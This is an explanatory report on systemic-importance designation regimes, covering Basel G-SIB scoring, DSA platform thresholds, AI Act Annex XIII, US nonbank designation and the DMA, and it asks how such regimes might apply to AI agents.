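# Systemic-importance designation as a model for regulating AI agents: Basel bank scores, the DSA user threshold and AI Act Annex XIII

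## What does it mean to designate a firm, service or model as systemically important?

Systemic-importance designation is a method of regulation in which a public authority names firms, services or models whose failure or misuse could damage a whole system, and the law places extra duties only on them. Bank regulators built the best-known version after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The European Union has since written comparable rules for online services and for AI models, and in August 2026 it used the rules for online services to designate ChatGPT. It is an open question whether the method also suits AI agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text.

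Some duties, such as holding a large extra layer of capital or studying how a service affects elections, are justified only where a great deal could go wrong. A village savings bank or a hobbyists' forum could hardly carry them, and the public would gain little if it did. They burden large companies too. As the legal scholar Garot points out in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, the EU's General Court regards the extra duties that the Digital Services Act (DSA) places on the largest online services as an interference with the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Legislators therefore need a defensible way to choose who bears such duties. One option is a designation regime, a rule under which an authority names the parties concerned.

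Designation usually supplements, rather than replaces, the more familiar rules that bind every firm in a field. The DSA, for example, includes general rules that have applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Banking has the same structure. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* describes a general package of capital reforms, Basel III, with additional buffers for the banks that matter most.

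Other rules depend on how a product is used. The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk when its purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs and arrange for human oversight, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act. The provider's size does not affect the classification. A tool that sorts job applications for forty small employers can be high-risk, while a far more popular tool for writing birthday poems is not. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no duties.

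Rules of this second kind suit a product with a known purpose. They work less well when thousands of businesses build one AI model into different products, because the model has no single use that a list could cover, and a fault in it can appear in all those products at once. Designation can apply to the model directly, but someone has to decide what "important" means and how to measure it.

### Three designation regimes

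The oldest of the three regimes covers banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that national authorities then put into law. One standard is used to identify global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, publishes the list each year. The Basel Committee's *Scope and definitions* explains that a bank that considers only its own gains ignores the damage its collapse would do to others, and that a bank that expects a government rescue has reason to take bigger risks. G-SIBs must therefore hold more capital so they can absorb larger losses and stay in business.

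Under the DSA, the European Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. The rationale, given in *DSA Recital 76*, is that once a service reaches a significant share of the EU's population, its risks may have a disproportionate impact, so its provider should meet the highest standard of care. The Commission made its first designations in April 2023. According to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, it designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has until January 2027 to comply. The duties include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections, public security and users' mental well-being. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service among the 28 services designated so far, according to Pinsent Masons'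 *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

The AI Act's regime covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many applications. Its heaviest model duties apply to those "with systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others of equivalent impact. Under Article 51, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model. In making that decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

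### Six design choices

Anyone who writes a designation regime has to make at least six choices, and the three regimes make them differently.

| Choice | Basel (banks) | DSA (online services) | AI Act (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of designation | Banking group | Service | Model |
| Indicators | Size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, difficulty of replacement, complexity | Monthly users in the EU | Capabilities, model size, training data, training compute, autonomy and others |
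| Combination | Weighted score | Single threshold | Unweighted list, beside a presumption from training compute |
| Yardstick | Relative | Absolute | Some of each |
| Room for judgment | Narrow | Very narrow | Wide |
| Duties | Graded | All-or-nothing | All-or-nothing |

The unit of designation, meaning what the authority names, can be a company, a service, a model or a particular deployment, such as one hospital's installation of a scheduling system. Basel scores are calculated for the whole banking group, because a bank could otherwise move business into a subsidiary and appear smaller than it is. The DSA decision names ChatGPT, and OpenAI carries the duties for that service. The choice of unit is awkward for AI products because one company can run several services on a single model, and one service can change models overnight.

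Indicators are measured quantities that serve as evidence of importance or risk. Nobody can measure the damage from a collapse that has not happened, so regulators count exposures, users or computing operations and assume that damage would rise with them. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged that assumption in court after the Commission designated its platform. It argued that counting users does not identify the platforms that endanger society, and that a qualitative criterion would do better. The General Court upheld the user count in September 2025, although in Garot's reading it seemed to accept that some kinds of platform are riskier than others. Zalando has appealed.

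A regime with several indicators needs a way to combine them. A weighted score gives each indicator a fixed share of the total, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another, and anyone with the data can check the sum. A single threshold avoids the problem because it uses only one number. An unweighted list, such as Annex XIII, sets out what the authority should look at but not how much each item counts, so two careful officials could apply it to the same facts and disagree. The Annex XIII list begins, in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation.

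A designation measure is relative if it compares a candidate with its peers and absolute if it uses a fixed quantity. Basel scores a bank by its share of the total for a large sample of banks, so no score would change if every bank doubled in size. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users stays the same however large other services become. Both kinds of measure have a drawback in a field that grows as fast as AI. A fixed compute threshold catches more models every year, including some that are no longer remarkable. A comparison with the most advanced models keeps up with progress, but it can stop covering an older model that is as dangerous as it was when it led the field. The AI Act uses both. Its definition of high-impact capabilities, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, refers to the most advanced models. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute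 exceeds a fixed amount, unless the party concerned shows otherwise.

Supervisory judgment is an authority's documented decision to depart from a quantitative result or add to it. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* allows it but expects it to be rare. The DSA obliges the Commission to designate a service that reaches the user threshold, so the Commission's discretion lies mainly in how it counts users and classifies services. Designation under Annex XIII depends mostly on judgment. Firms can predict how numerical criteria will apply to them and plan around them, for better or worse. More discretion lets an authority handle unusual cases but makes its decisions somewhat less predictable.

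Finally, duties can increase in steps or apply all at once. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sorts designated banks into five bands by score, with extra capital requirements that rise from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank just over the threshold faces a modest requirement. A platform that reaches 45 million users becomes subject to all the additional DSA duties. Further growth adds no duties, though the supervisory fee the platform pays to the Commission depends on its number of users.

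### AI agents and obligations based on agency

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings and takes actions that affect them, often over many steps. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* finds broad agreement on this core definition but little on what distinguishes agents from other AI. In practice, agents are set apart by their autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person approving each step.

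Paying an electricity bill shows the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot reads the bill, fills in the supplier's account number and the amount, and shows the draft to its user, who checks it and presses "send". An agent with access to the user's bank account reads the bill and pays it. Both products may use the same model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model misreads one bill in a thousand and that users notice nine out of ten mistakes in a draft. Over 10,000 bills, the chatbot's users would send one wrong payment and the agent would send ten, because no one checks the agent's payments before they are sent.

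An obligation based on agency applies, or becomes stricter, depending on how far a system acts on its own. For example, a rule could require an agent to ask a person before it pays more than a set sum. This rule would be pointless for a chatbot that cannot make payments. Neither Basel's indicators nor the DSA's user count could distinguish the agent from the chatbot, since a person who drafts a payment with the chatbot and a person who delegates one to the agent each count as a single user. Annex XIII comes closer, because the European Commission states that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a systemic-risk model.

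The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but does not specify the levels or attach duties to them. The Commission applies two existing definitions to agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and because it usually has some kind of interface, it also counts as an AI system. It can therefore fall under several sets of rules at once. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The provider of the underlying model may also have duties.

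It is uncertain how long this arrangement will last. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems and that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

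### Two meanings of systemic risk

People use "systemic risk" both for the harm that would follow if something failed and for the chance that it will fail. Bankers call the first loss given default and the second probability of default. The Basel Committee measures systemic importance by loss given default alone. Its rules forbid supervisors to count a bank's chance of failing when they use their judgment to adjust its score. The AI Act, by contrast, defines risk in general as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

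The simplest way to combine the chance of a failure with the harm it would cause is to multiply them. If *p* is the yearly chance and *H* the harm, the expected harm is *p* × *H* a year. Suppose a giant bank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, and its collapse would cost the world €500 billion. A smaller, reckless bank has a one-in-a-hundred chance, and its collapse would cost €50 billion. The expected harm is €0.5 billion a year for each, but Basel's method would still rank the giant far higher. There is a logic to this, because the method identifies banks with a large *H*, and the extra capital they must then hold lowers their *p*. Plans for winding up a failed bank in good order reduce *H* itself. The capital rules that apply to banks in general deal with recklessness.

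The DSA also separates the two factors, but in a different way. It designates services by their reach, which stands in for the size of the possible harm. The provider has to investigate which harms its service is likely to cause only after designation.

AI agents make it harder to separate the chance of harm from the amount. Autonomy affects the chance because a mistake takes effect before anyone has looked at it. It also affects the amount, because a system that can move money or change records can do more damage with one mistake than a system that only writes. Reach captures some of the effect on the amount but misses much of it, since an agent that operates the switches of a regional power grid might have only a dozen users. "Failure" is also harder to define for an agent than for a bank, which fails when it can no longer pay its debts. An agent can cause harm through a malfunction or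 an outage, or while working perfectly for a user with bad intentions.

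## How does the Basel Committee score a bank's systemic importance?

A bank's G-SIB score is a fixed-weight average of its market shares in 13 kinds of business. Supervisors measure each share against the total for a large sample of the world's biggest banks. As a rule, a bank that scores 1.3% or more is a G-SIB.

The Basel Committee published its first method in November 2011, in response to the financial crisis that began in 2007. Governments had rescued large banks on a massive scale, and as the Committee recalled in 2013, supervisors had few ways to stop one bank's problems from spreading. The method was meant to rank banks by the damage their failure would do, not by how likely they were to fail. The Committee chose a set of indicators over statistical models that estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk, because it thought the models were too new and doubted that their results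 were robust. Three of the five categories of indicators (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) followed a 2009 report to the G20 by international financial bodies. The Committee added cross-border activity because it wanted a global list, and complexity because a complicated bank is harder to wind up.

The current rules are in chapter SCO40 of the Basel Framework, the Committee's consolidated rulebook. A July 2018 revision added trading volume as the thirteenth indicator, and supervisors first applied the revision to data from the end of 2021.

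### The sample

The Committee measures each bank's share against the total for a sample of banks. The sample contains the world's 75 largest banks by total exposures, any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and any that national supervisors add. Getting into the sample is much easier than getting onto the G-SIB list. At the end of 2024, for example, the sample included 19 Chinese banks, only five of which are G-SIBs.

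Other banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish the same 13 figures, but they receive no score and their business does not count towards the totals. The Committee may soon raise this limit to €350 billion, which would cut the group by 60%, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

### The arithmetic, with one bank worked through

The score for a single indicator is:

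indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the sample's total)

Multiplying by 10,000 turns the share into basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. Each of the five categories counts for 20% of the final score. Indicators within a category count equally, except in substitutability, where underwriting and trading volume each have half the weight of custody or payments. The Basel Committee treats those two as a complementary pair, with underwriting reflecting a bank's role in issuing new securities and trading volume reflecting its role in their later resale.

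The table applies the formula to an invented bank. The totals, in billions of euros, are those the Basel Committee published for the end of 2024.

| Category | Indicator | Weight | Sample total | Invented bank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 | 3,000 | 267 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners | 10% | 26,525 | 800 | 302 |
| | Liabilities to foreigners | 10% | 21,778 | 600 | 276 |
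| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms | 6.67% | 11,305 | 250 | 221 |
| | Liabilities to other financial firms | 6.67% | 11,117 | 300 | 270 |
| | Securities the bank has issued | 6.67% | 20,204 | 400 | 198 |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody for clients | 6.67% | 227,864 | 5,000 | 219 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 | 100,000 | 290 |
| | Underwriting of shares and bonds | 3.33% | 9,105 | 200 | 220 |
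| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 242,670 (fixed income); 250,876 (shares and other securities) | 2% of each | 200 |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, at face value | 6.67% | 715,872 | 20,000 | 279 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 | 15 | 198 |
| | Securities for trading or available for sale | 6.67% | 4,445 | 120 | 270 |

Level 3 assets have no usable market price, so banks value them largely by their own estimates. Some of the figures, such as total exposures and derivatives, include a bank's insurance subsidiaries. The Committee added the subsidiaries partly because some countries already counted them and others did not, which made banks hard to compare.

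The bank's category scores are 267 for size, 289 for cross-border activity, 230 for interconnectedness, 240 for substitutability and 249 for complexity. Their average is 255, which puts the bank in the second of the five capital bands that the Committee calls buckets. The number of banks in each bucket comes from Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

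| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets after an adjustment that makes risky ones count for more. If the invented bank has €1,000 billion of them, it must hold an extra €15 billion of capital. With a score of 229, it would need an extra €10 billion. A single point at the edge of a bucket can therefore change the requirement by €5 billion, and some banks try to lower their year-end figures. The Committee deliberately keeps the top bucket empty, with an unusually large step up in capital, to discourage the biggest banks from becoming more important. If a bank enters it, the Committee will add another bucket above it.

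### The cap on substitutability

Substitutability measures how hard it would be for customers to get the same services from another bank. It is the only category with a maximum score, which is 500 points. From three years of trial data, the Committee found that the category affected scores more than it had intended, because a few banks dominate custody, payments and underwriting.

A bank that held €45,000 billion of securities in custody for its clients and did almost nothing else would have a fifth of the sample's custody business. That would give it about 1,975 points on the custody indicator and 658 in the substitutability category. Without the cap, the category would add 132 points to the bank's overall score, enough to pass the 130-point cut-off and make it a G-SIB on custody alone. The cap limits the category's contribution to 100 points, so no bank can become a G-SIB through substitutability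 alone.

Once a bank reaches the 500-point cap, adding custody business or shedding a little of it does not change its score. The Basel Committee seems to have seen the cap as temporary, because in the version of the rules that took effect in January 2021 it planned to look for other ways to measure substitutability so that it could remove the cap. The November 2021 version no longer includes that plan, and the cap remains in place.

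### Why a score can stay the same while a bank grows

Because the score is a share, growth common to all banks cancels out. The sample's total exposures rose 69%, from €66,313 billion at the end of 2013 to €112,282 billion at the end of 2024. A bank with €2,000 billion of exposures would have scored 302 points for size in 2013 but only 178 in 2024. To keep its 302 points, it would have had to grow to about €3,390 billion. The comparison is a little rough, because the sample's membership changes and the later figure includes insurance subsidiaries, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

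The other totals grew at very different rates. Assets in custody rose by 128% over the same period, while the face value of privately negotiated derivatives rose by only 12%. A bank that kept both businesses the same size would have lost more than half its share of custody but only about a tenth of its share of derivatives.

If all banks doubled in size, the failure of any one of them could well do more damage than before, but their scores would not change. The capital requirement makes up for some of this. It is a percentage of the bank's assets, so a bank that doubles in size while its score stays the same must hold twice as much extra capital in euros. But growth across the whole sector does not move a bank into a higher bucket or add new banks to the list.

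The result also depends on how many banks are in the sample. With 75 identical banks, each would score 133 and all would be G-SIBs. Adding three more identical banks would lower every score to 128, and none would be G-SIBs, even though any one bank's failure would do no less damage than before.

The Committee originally planned to keep the totals fixed for three years. This would have made the score closer to an absolute measure, so that a bank could aim for a lower one without worrying about what its rivals did. The Committee dropped the plan in 2013 for two reasons. First, the method converts everything into euros, so a 10% rise in the dollar would have raised an American bank's dollar business by 10% against a fixed total, even if the bank had done nothing. Second, scores would have jumped every third year, when the Committee updated the totals. It now updates them annually, but it has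 not changed the cut-off or the bucket boundaries since it set them with data from the end of 2012.

American banks are scored on both a relative and a fixed measure. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), so national authorities can set stricter requirements. The US Federal Reserve calculates a second score, using fixed coefficients in place of the yearly totals, and applies whichever result is stricter. A bank's second score rises when the bank grows, even if its rivals grow just as fast. Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026) reports that six American banks have higher surcharges at home than under the Basel rules, and that the gap is the widest on record. General growth in banking would tend to widen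 it, though other differences between the methods, such as the Federal Reserve's indicator for short-term funding, also contribute. The Federal Reserve has proposed adjusting its coefficients each year for inflation and economic growth, which would bring the second score closer to a relative measure.

### The annual timetable and the 2026 list

Each list uses data from about a year earlier. Most banks report their position as of 31 December, but a few countries use other dates. For the 2025 list, Japanese and Indian banks reported theirs as of the following March. The Committee checks the data from June to August, calculates the scores in August, then approves the results and passes them to the Financial Stability Board, which publishes the list in November. In 2025, the Committee approved the results on 2 October (Basel Committee, 2025). On the day the Board published the list, the Committee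 released the sample totals and each bank's indicators (Basel Committee, 2025), so anyone can reproduce the scores in a spreadsheet.

Higher capital requirements take effect in January, fourteen months after the list is published, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). A move to a lower bucket takes effect immediately unless the national authority delays it. A bank that had become more important by the end of 2025 therefore has until 1 January 2028 to hold the extra capital. This two-year delay is probably tolerable for banks, whose business changes slowly, but an AI company might replace its main model several times in that period.

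The Financial Stability Board published the latest list on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, but two changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third, and the Japanese group MUFG moved down from the second to the first. Walker (2026), in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, gives their new surcharges as 2% and 1%, respectively.

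JP Morgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) lists Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) in the third. ICBC had risen to that bucket the year before, the first Chinese bank to do so.

The list has had the same members for three years in a row, though banks move between buckets more often than they join or leave the list. The Financial Stability Board attributed the changes in both 2025 and 2026 mainly to shifts in the banks' activities, and in both years complexity contributed more to movements in scores than any other category. 第一财经 also describes size as a weaker driver of scores than it used to be.

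### Are equal weights a good idea?

Equal weights are a reasonable default because there is little evidence about which features of a bank make its collapse more damaging. Few banks of this size have failed, and governments rescued many of those that came close. Equal weights are also easy to explain and hard to lobby over, since a government that wanted a lower weight for its own banks' speciality would have to justify the change.

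The exact weights hardly matter for many banks. The invented bank's five category scores all lie between 230 and 289, so any weighted average of them does too, and the bank would be in the second bucket whatever weights the Committee had chosen. Large banks with a broad mix of business tend to have category scores this close together.

Whether a specialist bank is designated can depend on how the categories are weighted, and the Committee had little evidence for choosing the weights. Suppose a custody bank scores the maximum of 500 for substitutability and 50 in each of the other four categories. With equal weights, its overall score is 140, and it is a G-SIB. If substitutability counted for 10% and each of the others for 22.5%, its score would be 95, well below the cut-off.

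Equal weights also do not give the categories equal influence. Custody had an outsized effect before the cap because a few banks do so much of it that their shares are very high. A score for AI agents would have the same problem if two or three agents made nearly all automated payments. The payments indicator could then determine which agents were designated, whatever its official weight.

There is a further oddity in how much business it takes to change a score. At the totals for the end of 2024, one point on the overall score corresponds to about:

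- €1,070 billion of derivatives, at face value
- €340 billion of assets in custody
- €56 billion of total exposures
- €27 billion of claims on foreigners
- €1.1 billion of Level 3 assets

A bank could lower its score by about nine points by selling €10 billion of Level 3 assets or by cutting its total exposures by nearly €500 billion. Some difference makes sense because Level 3 assets can be very hard to sell in a crisis, but nobody chose this ratio, which results from the banks in the sample holding so few of these assets. That small total may also help explain why complexity accounts for so much of the movement in scores, since even a modest change in it can shift banks' shares considerably.

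Another criticism is that size counts for more than its official 20%. All the indicators measure amounts, so a bank that does twice as much of every kind of business as another scores twice as high in every category, including complexity (leaving the cap aside). The Committee could have measured complexity as a proportion of a bank's assets, but then a tiny firm that traded only exotic derivatives would have scored highest for complexity. If the aim is to measure damage to the world economy, amounts are the better choice, even though they make the five categories less distinct than they look.

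The harder problem is that the method adds the categories together, although the dangers may multiply. A bank that scores 250 for size and 50 for complexity gets the same overall score as an otherwise identical bank that scores 150 for each. But if complexity makes every euro of a failed bank's business slower and more expensive to sort out, the second bank could do more harm. Changing the weights would not fix this, because a weighted average gives complexity the same effect whatever the bank's size.

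Definitions can matter as much as weights. The cross-border category depends on what counts as a border, which is disputed for banks in the European banking union, a group of countries with a common system of bank supervision. Mok (2026) reports that an EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas's cross-border activity. If the invented bank could also halve its cross-border figures, its score would drop from 255 to about 226, and it would move down a bucket without any change in its business. In May the Basel Committee (2026) agreed to consult on whether to write the special treatment of exposures within the banking union into its method, and in October it opened a consultation on the method (Basel Committee, 2026).

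## When does judgment decide instead of a number?

Supervisors can override a bank's G-SIB score, but the Basel Committee allows this only in exceptional cases, and very few are on record. Other regulators rely on judgment much more. In the United States, judgment largely determines which insurers and other nonbank companies come under extra supervision. Two recent EU laws, one covering digital markets and the other covering companies that supply technology to financial firms, start with numbers and leave the authority to assess what can't be decided by numbers alone.

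### The Basel overlay

The Basel rules require the Committee to calculate every score first. Supervisors can then propose moving a bank to a higher or lower bucket, or adding a bank that scored below the 130-point cut-off to the G-SIB list. The Committee calls this step the judgmental overlay. Earlier in the process, supervisors can also add banks to the sample or, if they have a compelling reason, leave out a bank that was a G-SIB the year before.

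Four principles restrict the overlay. The first is that the bar for adjusting a bank's score should be high. In 2013 the Basel Committee reserved adjustments for "exceptional, egregious cases" and made them subject to review by supervisors from other countries. The second is that adjustments can consider only the damage a bank's failure would do, so evidence of reckless lending cannot raise a score.

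The third principle excludes opinions about the quality of a country's regulation or its arrangements for winding up failed banks. A government cannot get a lower score for its largest bank by citing an excellent bankruptcy law. Supervisors can still act on such concerns separately, for example by demanding more capital from a G-SIB that has no credible plan for its own failure. Finally, the case for an adjustment must rest on well-documented and verifiable information, whether quantitative or qualitative.

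Some of the quantitative evidence comes from ancillary indicators, such as retail funding and the number of countries in which a bank operates. Banks report these along with the 13 main indicators, but only the main indicators count toward the score. Suppose a bank scores 125 and has subsidiaries in 60 countries, far more than its peers. A supervisor could cite the number of countries as evidence that the bank's failure would be unusually hard to manage.

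Qualitative evidence covers things that no indicator captures well. The Committee gives the example of a major restructuring. UBS took over Credit Suisse in June 2023, but the G-SIB list published that November used figures from the end of 2022, when the two were still separate banks. A mechanical calculation would have ranked Credit Suisse as an independent bank and missed UBS's growth. The list instead left out Credit Suisse and moved UBS up one bucket, to the second.

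A bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of other countries where it does business propose most adjustments. The Committee turns these proposals into recommendations, and the Financial Stability Board and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee. The published procedure includes no hearing for the bank, and it is quick because it has to be finished in time for the November list.

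A challenge to a bank's score must materially change how the bank is treated. Arguing that a bank with 255 points deserves 240 would be pointless, because both scores are in the second bucket. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its own bank's capital requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for a foreign supervisor. The Committee explains this difference by saying that it sets minimum standards. Whether or not the Committee intended it, the rule also guards against a home supervisor that wants to protect a national champion and a foreign one that wants to burden a competitor of its own country's banks.

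Outsiders can more easily detect an adjustment than learn the reason for it. The Basel Committee warns that judgment may put a bank in a bucket that does not match its score, and anyone can look for mismatches in the figures it publishes. The rules require supervisors to explain qualitative judgments thoroughly, but do not clearly require a public explanation. The text the Financial Stability Board published with its 2025 list did not discuss judgment.

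### Documented departures from the score

The first list, in November 2011, had 29 banks. Of these, 27 qualified by score, and home supervisors added the other two. The best-documented departure from the scores since then concerns the European banking union.

In May 2022 the Basel Committee agreed to use supervisory judgment to recognise the union's progress. The method appears in the European Central Bank's *Governing Council statement on the treatment of the European banking union* (2022). Each G-SIB with its headquarters in the union gets a second score, which treats its business in other banking-union countries as domestic. The bank then receives credit for 66% of the difference:

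adjusted score = ordinary score − 0.66 × (ordinary score − second score)

The credit is only partial because some elements of the banking union are still missing. The adjustment can lower a bank by at most one bucket and cannot take it off the list. It does not change the scores or buckets of banks outside the union.

BNP Paribas is the bank that gained from the adjustment for banking-union business. For the 2022 list, the Banque de France (2023) gives its scores as 277 for size, 301 for interconnectedness, 226 for substitutability, 317 for complexity and 603 for cross-border activity. The average is 345, which falls in the third bucket, with a surcharge of 2%. Suppose that treating banking-union business as domestic cut the cross-border score to 400 (an invented figure). The average would then fall by 41 points to 304. Credit for 66% of that drop would give an adjusted score of 318, in the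 second bucket, where the surcharge is 1.5%. The bank would then need €500 million less capital for every €100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

BNP Paribas's cross-border score needed to fall by only about a fifth for the bank to move down. Risk.net's *Eurozone G-Sib waiver cuts BNP Paribas a break* confirms that the adjustment lowered the bank's surcharge that year.

Few other banks could have benefited. The other three French G-SIBs, Crédit Agricole, Société Générale and BPCE, scored 223, 201 and 138, so they were already in the lowest bucket. Even if all of BPCE's cross-border business had been within the banking union, reducing its adjusted score to 124, it would have remained a G-SIB with the same surcharge. The gain is also limited because the adjusted score excludes European banks' business within the union from the sample total as well as from each bank's own figures. A bank's share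 therefore falls only if the excluded business makes up a larger part of its own cross-border activity than of the sample's.

*Handful of EU banks reap benefits from domestic exposure carve-out* reports that 17 banks took part in the parallel exercise in 2022. Three of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the reduction in scores, and only one saved any capital. BNP Paribas was again the sole beneficiary in 2023, according to *EU exposures carve-out cuts BNPP’s G-Sib surcharge once more*. Although only one of the roughly 30 banks on the list benefited, the adjustment is hardly exceptional in the usual sense, because supervisors apply the same formula to a whole group of banks every year. It is closer to an amendment to the scoring method, made under a power intended for individual cases.

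Treating the banking union as one country also fits awkwardly with the principle that opinions about a country's arrangements for failed banks should play no part, because the main reason for doing so is that the union's members have pooled much of their bank supervision and their handling of failures. Defenders can reply that the adjustment corrects an indicator and does not reward good regulation. The Committee counts cross-border business partly because authorities in different countries find it hard to coordinate when a bank fails, and that problem should be smaller where they share institutions. This argument is reasonable, but a country with an unusually good treaty with its neighbours could make a similar one.

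The way the Committee reached its agreement drew more criticism. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, objected that nobody had published a detailed proposal for public comment. Its members compete with BNP Paribas, so they had an interest in objecting, but the European Central Bank did not publish the formula until a month after the Committee had agreed to it. Risk.net's *EU G-Sibs’ score win is political boost, but no panacea* describes a "discreet accord" whose value for Europe was more political than financial. *BNP Paribas poised for fresh G-Sib score cut via intra-EU waiver* reports that American supervisors later resisted the adjustment.

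National rules can cancel much of the benefit of a favourable international judgment. By November 2026 the adjustment no longer kept BNP Paribas in the second bucket, and the bank moved up. According to BNP Paribas (2026), however, a separate French requirement for systemically important banks will also reach 2% in January 2028, and only the higher of the two counts. A lower bucket would therefore not have reduced this part of the bank's capital requirement. It would still have mattered for the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without adjusting for risk. BNP Paribas expects its leverage requirement to rise from 3.85% to 4.10% if its classification and one other requirement stay the same.

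### American nonbanks: judgment first

After the financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. The law lists ten considerations, such as leverage and links to other large firms, and lets the Council add any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate, but assigns no weights. Under its 2012 guidance, the Council used numbers only to narrow the field, starting with companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds. The Council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife, a large life insurer,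 in December 2014. The vote on MetLife was nine to one, with the member appointed for insurance expertise dissenting.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation on three grounds. First, the Council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach. Second, it had added up what other firms could lose from their dealings with MetLife without properly estimating what they would lose or showing that the losses would destabilise them. Third, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although a heavy cost might weaken the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on these points.

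The Council also released the other three companies, and by October 2018 no nonbank was left under this power. In 2019 it adopted guidance that made new designations harder. It would first try to address risky activities across a whole industry, and would designate a company only after assessing its likelihood of distress and finding that the benefits of designation outweighed the costs. New guidance in November 2023 removed these requirements. President Trump's appointees led the Council in 2019, and President Biden's led it in 2023. The law stayed the same, and a future majority can rewrite the guidance again.

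### The Digital Markets Act: a presumption that firms can rebut

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes rules on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must also have operated at this scale for long enough and in enough EU countries. A company above the thresholds can argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper. In 2023 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that its market value came mostly from China, that TikTok was a challenger to larger rivals, and that users could easily use several social networks at once. The Commission rejected these arguments, and the EU's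 General Court upheld its decision in July 2024. The court observed that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and that young people in particular spent a lot of time on it. ByteDance appealed the court's ruling.

In September 2023 the Commission accepted other companies' arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways for businesses, although all three exceeded the thresholds. In February 2024, after five-month investigations, it reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. The successful arguments concerned the role of a particular service, whereas much of ByteDance's case concerned the company's circumstances. That may have affected the outcome, though TikTok was also much more important to its business users than Bing was to its own.

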